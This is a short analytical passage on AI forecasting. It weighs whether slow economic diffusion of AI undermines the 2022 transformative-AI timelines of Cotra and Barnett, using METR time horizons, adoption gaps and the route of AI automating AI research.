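The main forecasters who updated their timelines in 2022 didn't predict that AI would have transformed the economy by now, so slow diffusion doesn't count heavily against them. Barnett's 2047 date already included years of regulatory delay, and Cotra gave transformative AI only about a 10% chance of arriving by 2026. Both thought the economy would most likely look much as usual in late 2026.

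The revenue evidence favours the update. Cotra was cautious in 2022 partly because language models had little commercial use, and sales since then have removed that reason.

Slow diffusion is a better argument against moving timelines much further than the forecasters did. METR's time horizons suggest that AI could do most work on a computer by about 2030 if the recent pace holds. If Alexander's median gap of ten years follows, AI would be doing half of that work in about 2040, which is Cotra's date. Barnett's date of 2047 allows for the same ten-year gap even if AGI arrives as late as 2037. But if AI spreads as slowly as the personal computer did, AGI would have to arrive by 2027 for his date to hold.

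These calculations assume that AI has to transform the economy one employer at a time. Cotra's 2022 forecast relied more on AI automating AI research, which depends much less on adoption in shops and hospitals than on progress inside a few laboratories. A forecaster who finds that route convincing can accept every number in the Census series and still think 2040 is too late, while anyone who doubts it has good reason to expect TAI well after AGI.
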